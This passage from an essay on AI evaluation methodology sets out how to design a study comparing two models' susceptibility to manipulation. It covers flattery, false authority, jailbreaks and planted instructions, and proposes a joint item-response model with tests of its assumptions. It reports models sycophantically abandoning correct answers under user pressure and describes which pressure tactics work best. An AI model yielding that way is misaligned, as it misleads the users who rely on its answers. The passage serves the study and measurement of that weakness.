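A comparison is also more credible when different kinds of test support it. Claude models resisted manipulation better than Gemini models in the film experiment, INFUSE, aiXamine, FAR.AI's tests and the public competition on planted instructions. These tests used different attempts, formats and judges, so a flaw in any one of them can't explain the pattern. However, they also covered different model versions, and the pattern may not hold for every kind of pressure, since Gemini rarely gave in on Yang and colleagues' political questions.

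A buyer who is worried about jailbreaks therefore has good reason, based on FAR.AI's leaderboard, to prefer Claude Fable 5 to Grok 4.5. The leaderboard does not help the buyer choose between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because both scored zero.

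## A study design that could support the claim

To distinguish between two models as close as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, an evaluator needs a study designed to compare them. The evaluator must give both models the same tasks and manipulation attempts in the same formats, and decide what counts as a win before seeing any results.

### State the estimand

The evaluator first writes down the tasks, manipulation attempts and formats the claim should cover, and how to decide which answer is appropriate. For a medical chatbot, the estimand might be how much flattery, insistence and false authority lower the odds of an appropriate answer to patients' questions in chats of up to three turns. The appropriate answer is the one best supported by the information the model has at that point.

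The evaluator also has to say whether the claim covers only the tested items. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published as AI 800-3 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that could have been included. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Calling a model "less manipulable" is a generalized claim because it extends beyond the tested items.

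### Cross the models with everything else

Yang and colleagues came close to the design this requires. They planned 26,000 conversations, running ten model set-ups on 200 items under 13 kinds of pressure. They then fitted a logistic regression with interactions and measured how much worse it fitted without each factor. The full regression scored 0.523 for fit. Removing the kind of task lowered that score by 0.485, removing the model lowered it by 0.139, and removing the kind of pressure lowered it by 0.009. The last figure is probably low because only an opening line varied between the kinds of pressure. When the task matters that much more than the model, even a small difference between the tasks given to two models could outweigh the difference between the models.

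Each task should appear in four conditions.

| Condition | What the user adds | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing, or a request for a final answer | The starting point |
| Bare mention | The wrong answer, without endorsing it | The effect of merely seeing that answer |
| Pressure | The wrong answer, with no good reason to accept it | Susceptibility |
| Warranted persuasion | Real evidence for a different answer | Openness to evidence |

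Evaluators usually leave out a control prompt that mentions an answer without endorsing it, but the mention alone can account for much of the apparent effect of pressure. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* tested 13 versions of small open-weight models on multiple-choice questions. Telling a model only that B was one of the options moved it towards B at least half as far as telling it that a professor had said B. By contrast, De Marez and colleagues found that social context without a suggested answer, such as a user claiming to be a professor, flipped under 1% of answers. Mentioning a letter may matter less in free text, where the model doesn't choose among letters.

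On questions with no agreed answer, the evaluator can balance the starting answers instead. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) uses moral stories and plants a verdict in the conversation as the model's own earlier answer. Each story appears in versions that plant either verdict and list the options in either order, so a preference for one verdict or for the first option largely cancels out.

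Every combination needs at least two runs to distinguish a weakness to one particular attempt from noise. Further runs are often a poor use of money. Messing compared ways of spending a fixed budget on the knowledge test MMLU, and asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as spending the money on more questions and then more prompt wordings. The best balance depends on the task. NIST describes two sets of questions on which models averaged about 83%. Results on one set varied more from question to question, so it needs more questions, while results on the other varied more between runs of the same question, so it needs more runs.

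People then label a random sample of replies from each model in each format, and the evaluator corrects each model's scores using the judge's error rates for that model.

### Fit one model to both conditions

Percentage points and logits can rank the same two models differently, as they did for the invented models A and B in the persuasion experiments. A joint model keeps the starting point and the effect of pressure apart by estimating both from the same data:

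neutral condition: logit P(appropriate answer) = θ − b

under pressure: logit P(appropriate answer) = θ − b − (η + s)

θ is now the AI model's ability to find the appropriate answer without interference, and b is the difficulty of the task. η (eta) is the AI model's susceptibility, and s is the strength of the particular attempt. As with θ and b in an ordinary item response model, the responses don't fix a zero point for η and s, so the evaluator makes s average zero over a set of anchor attempts. η is then the number of logits that an average anchor attempt takes away.

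The equation belongs to a family of models that De Boeck and Wilson brought together in *Explanatory Item Response Models* (2004). The simplest item response models are descriptive, which means they give each person and each item a number but don't explain it. Explanatory models add predictors, which can be properties of persons, of items or of person-item pairs (De Boeck and Wilson, *Explanatory Response Models*, 2018). The idea of giving each respondent a starting level and a separate amount of change comes from Susan Embretson's 1991 model of learning. Cho, Athay and Preacher (2013) later combined the two approaches to explain why some groups change more than others. Embretson's learners usually gain from one test to the next, whereas here the change is a loss.

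No published study appears to have fitted this exact equation to AI models' answers, so the equation is an illustration. De Marez and colleagues come closest. They also separate a model's starting margin from the effect of pressure, but they measure both from the probabilities the models gave to two options. Many commercial chatbots don't reveal those probabilities, and free-text replies have no fixed options, so the evaluator would have to estimate both quantities from repeated answers.

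Here are A and B again, with b and s set to zero for the first four rows.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 2.94 | 0.41 |
| η | 1.21 | 0.61 |
| Appropriate answers, neutral | 95% | 60% |
| Appropriate answers, under pressure | 85% | 45% |
| Under pressure, on tasks that start at 75% | 47% | 62% |

In the last row, both models start at 75%, or 1.10 logits. Pressure lowers A to 1.10 − 1.21 = −0.11, or 47%, and B to 1.10 − 0.61 = 0.49, or 62%. B is therefore less susceptible. However, A gives more appropriate answers under pressure on the original tasks, so it is still the better choice for someone who will use the models on those tasks.

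The evaluator can also test the prediction in the last row. According to the equation, A starts at 75% on tasks with a difficulty of 1.84 and B on tasks with a difficulty of −0.69, so the evaluator can give each model tasks at its own level and check whether the results come out near 47% and 62%. With about 175 independent tasks per model, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. Real models also have uneven knowledge, so both will usually answer some of the same tasks appropriately about three quarters of the time. Those tasks make a cleaner test because the content is the same for both models.

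Warranted persuasion needs its own term. When the evidence supports the appropriate answer, the logit becomes θ − b + (ω + e), where ω (omega) is the model's responsiveness to evidence and e is the strength of the evidence. Suppose two models both have an η of 0.1, so a test of pressure alone would rate them equal, but ω is 0.1 for one and 2 for the other. On tasks where both start with a 25% chance of giving the appropriate answer, evidence of average strength raises the first model's chance to 27% and the second's to 71%.

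In practice the evaluator also adds random terms for the tasks, the attempts and the interaction between model and attempt. This makes the equation a generalized linear mixed model, which Keller and colleagues recommend to AI evaluators. On their benchmarks, mixed models and simple averages gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the mixed models' intervals were narrower. The extra precision depends on additional assumptions, which NIST asks evaluators to disclose.

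### Check the assumptions

The joint model assumes that an attempt removes the same number of logits regardless of how strongly the AI model favored its answer. *Locating Sycophancy* offers a way to check this. It sorts the questions each model answers correctly into fifths, by how far the right answer leads the suggested wrong one, and measures the effect of a suggestion in each fifth. When the suggestion came before the question, its effect varied by at most a factor of two or three across the fifths, while the lead grew several-fold, so using one η per model is a tolerable simplification in that case.

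The assumption of a fixed loss of logits failed for at least one model when the suggestion came as a reply to the model's answer. Llama-3.1's base version, which hasn't been trained as a chat assistant, changed its answer on about half of the questions, however large its lead had been. A fixed loss can't produce that pattern, because answers with larger leads should change less often. An evaluator who finds this should drop the single η and report results separately for firmly and loosely held answers.

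A logit may also mean different things for different models. De Marez and colleagues compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. Pressure moved the trained versions 2.67 logits further at the median, but their starting margins were also 3.9 times as spread out. Measured against each model's own spread, the difference was close to zero and within the margin of error, so the larger shift in logits doesn't by itself show that the trained versions were more susceptible.

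If A's starting logits varied twice as much as B's across tasks, A's η of 1.21 would be no larger than B's 0.61 relative to that variation. A study should report η both in raw logits and relative to the variation, because I don't expect the two always to agree. Raw logits are the right scale for predicting which answers will flip, but the relative scale is closer to what people mean when they ask how much weight a model gives to the user.

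### Add a term for the format

Suppose the evaluator also runs agent tasks and lets both θ and η differ by format. If θ were held fixed, a format that made the tasks harder in the neutral condition would distort the estimate of susceptibility. In chat, η is still 1.21 for A and 0.61 for B, but in agent tasks it is 0.40 for A and 0.60 for B.

On tasks that start at 75%, A now falls to 67% in agent tasks and B to 62%, the reverse of the order in chat. Weighting the two formats equally gives averages of about 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, which makes B look less susceptible overall, but that difference disappears once agent tasks make up more than three quarters of the mix. The evaluator can say that B is less susceptible in chat and, if the 0.20 gap in agent tasks exceeds its margin of error, that A is less susceptible there. Neither result supports a claim about the models in general.

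Shifts of this size are realistic. In *Locating Sycophancy*, a user saying "I think the answer is X" flipped 12–52% of the chat-trained models' correct answers when it came before the question, and 61–100% when it came after the model had answered.

### Partial invariance and the anchor attempts

Within one format, a single η per model also requires the gap between the models to be the same for every type of attempt. Suppose the chat results for each type of attempt are as follows, in logits lost.

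| Attempt | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Insistence | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Invented majority | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| False authority | 2.14 | 0.64 | 1.50 |
| Average | 1.21 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Full invariance fails because false authority is far more effective against A than expected from the other rows. Under partial invariance, the evaluator keeps the three consistent types as anchors and gives false authority a separate strength for each model. This changes η to 0.90 for A and 0.60 for B. Relative to the anchors, false authority is 1.24 logits stronger against A and 0.04 logits stronger against B. The evaluator still reports the false-authority results, as a specific weakness of A.

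The choice of anchors alone has halved the general gap, from 0.60 to 0.30. If false authority had been the only anchor, the gap would have been 1.50. As with anchor items in a DIF analysis, the evaluator can't tell from the responses which choice is right, so they should choose the anchors in advance and then test how much the choice matters. Freeing each of the four types in turn gives gaps between 0.30 and 0.70. B stays ahead in every case, so the direction of the result is secure, but its size depends on the anchors.

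Average success rates for each type of attempt can't replace this check, because they can be equal even when models have opposite weaknesses. If one model gave in to 10% of flattery attempts and 60% of false-authority attempts, and another did the opposite, both tactics would average 35%. *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a simulation of emergency-room consultations, found that five persuasion tactics worked about equally often, from 35.1% to 39.3% of the time. Those averages alone don't establish its conclusion that models vulnerable to one form of pressure are generally vulnerable to all.

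To find such patterns, the evaluator has to estimate the interaction between each model and each attempt. *Rating the Raters* (2026) did the equivalent for nine language models that rated texts on ten items related to hate speech. Of the 90 interactions, 30 were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce four or five. Exceptions may be just as common among manipulation attempts, and if most attempts are exceptions, there is no general η to compare.

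### Decide in advance when to report no ranking

An evaluator who sees the results first can nearly always find a set of anchors, formats and scoring rules that gives a clear winner. The analysis plan should therefore be public before the main runs begin. *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of two Llama models, registered its mixed-effects regression in this way. A reasonable plan would allow an overall ranking only if all of the following hold:

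1. In every format, the 95% interval for the difference in η lies on the same side of zero.
2. The order survives freeing each type of attempt in turn and leaving out each writer's attempts.
3. The order is the same under every scoring rule that the evaluator listed as defensible, after correction for the judge's errors.
4. The less susceptible model is not less responsive to evidence by more than a stated margin, such as 0.3 logits.
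5. The joint model's predictions hold on tasks where the models start level.

If any condition fails, the study reports results by format and type of attempt, with no overall winner.

The first condition requires positive evidence in each format because a small study can easily miss a real difference between formats. This makes the rule strict. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap in each of three formats, and the results are independent, it has only a 51% chance of detecting it in all three. Many true differences will therefore be reported as "no overall ranking", which seems acceptable when the alternative is a general claim based on one format. Separate claims about three formats need wider intervals, about 98.3% each, to keep the overall chance of a false alarm near 5%.

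A claim that passes should state its scope and appear alongside the model versions, settings and dates. A claim about chat alone might read: "On patients' medical questions, in chats of up to three turns, B lost 0.60 fewer logits than A to flattery, insistence, invented majorities and false authority (95% interval 0.28 to 0.92)."

How far a claim generalizes depends on what the study sampled. De Marez and colleagues found that instruction training cut the flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3%, based on 28,704 paired observations from only 87 questions and 23 pairs of models. The 7-point benefit had an interval of 5.2 to 8.9 points when the researchers resampled the questions, but it was no longer reliable when they treated the pairs of models as the sample. Their data show that instruction training benefited these models on average, but not that it would benefit a new model.

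### Cost, and what to do with less

A study of two models with 100 tasks, 12 attempts, three conditions without pressure, two formats and two runs would take 12,000 conversations. Giving each task a random four of the 12 attempts, the same four for both models, cuts this to 5,600. The human labels may cost more than the conversations. The study needs 100 to 450 labelled replies per model and format, depending on how good the judge is, or 400 to 1,800 in total.

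Cutting the number of attempts would weaken the study more than any other cut. If the gap between the models varies from attempt to attempt with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, 12 attempts give a margin of error of about 0.32, which is small enough to establish a gap of 0.60. Four attempts give a margin of 0.80, which is too large.

A small pilot shows where else to spend money. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running every combination of five prompts and three judges eight times cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. These figures are for an average safety score, so the best plan for comparing two models may differ.

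A study can include only as many models as exist, whatever its budget, and this limits how complex the equation can be. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found in simulations that adding items does little to make up for a shortage of models when estimating the items' properties. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tried to estimate a separate discrimination for each item from 15 models. The fit did not converge, and the ability estimates ranged from −15.9 to 11.1. A version with equal discriminations converged and preserved the study's ranking. The joint model above also gives every item the same discrimination, because a study of this size probably can't support a more complex equation.

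Adaptive testing is infeasible for the same reason. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used 41 items to match ability estimates from a 5,600-item benchmark fairly closely, but they calibrated the items on results from more than 3,000 models. Nobody has that much data for a bank of manipulation attempts.

An evaluator who can't fit the joint model can instead run a paired test, which doesn't require a latent trait. The evaluator picks tasks on which the two models do about equally well in the neutral condition, applies the same manipulation attempts to both, and compares the results task by task. The tasks have to be matched using the models' own neutral answers, because question writers' difficulty labels are a poor guide. On a set of hard science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between these labels and how hard the questions were for the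 models.

The answers used for matching must also be separate from the answers being compared, or lucky guesses will look like yielding. Yang and colleagues did this without extra runs. Each of their items appeared in 13 conversations that opened with the same neutral question, so for each conversation they used the opening answers from the other 12 to judge whether the model could solve the item.

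Suppose A and B each answer 200 matched tasks appropriately about 75% of the time, and the evaluator then applies one manipulation attempt to each task. Both models now answer appropriately on 74 tasks, only A does on 20, only B does on 50, and neither does on 56. A's total is therefore 94 (47%) and B's is 124 (62%). The 15-point gap comes entirely from the 70 tasks on which the models differ, and its 95% margin of error is about 8 points if the tasks are independent. If the same few manipulation attempts are reused across the 200 tasks, the margin should instead be calculated from the difference between the models on each attempt.

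The paired test covers only tasks on which the models perform equally well before pressure is applied, so it can't predict how they will behave on other tasks. The tasks it covers may be unusually hard for the stronger model or unusually easy for the weaker one. An even simpler study may be enough for a buyer with one use in mind, who could run both models on a sample of the real tasks, with and without realistic pressure, and count the inappropriate answers.
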